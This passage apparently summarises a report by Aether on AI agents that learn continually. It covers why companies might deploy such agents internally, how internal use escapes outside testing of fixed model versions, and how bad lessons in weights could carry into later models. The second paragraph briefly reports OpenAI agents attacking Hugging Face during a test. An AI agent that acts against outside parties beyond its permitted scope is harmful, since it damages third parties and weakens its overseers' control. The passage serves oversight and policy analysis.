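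A company might use such agents internally well before it sells them. Its research agents work for one employer, often on the same code, so the company has less need to keep different users' data apart. It also has the staff and computers for frequent training, and may gain more from a better AI researcher than from a better customer-service agent. Aether raises internal use as an open question, and these incentives don't show that any company has done so.

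Internal use would avoid directly exposing the public to an untested agent, but it would also remove some outside scrutiny. Government institutes usually test a fixed version that the developer intends to release, so they wouldn't learn how an internal agent had changed since. An agent kept inside a company can still have effects outside it, as when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. And if an internal agent helps build the next model, a bad lesson in its weights could influence a product that doesn't include the agent.

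Aether suggests publishing a benchmark of each learning method's interpretability alongside its performance, so that developers compete on readability. It also warns that developers might work on small improvements in the score, when the difference that matters most is between lessons stored as text and lessons stored in weights.
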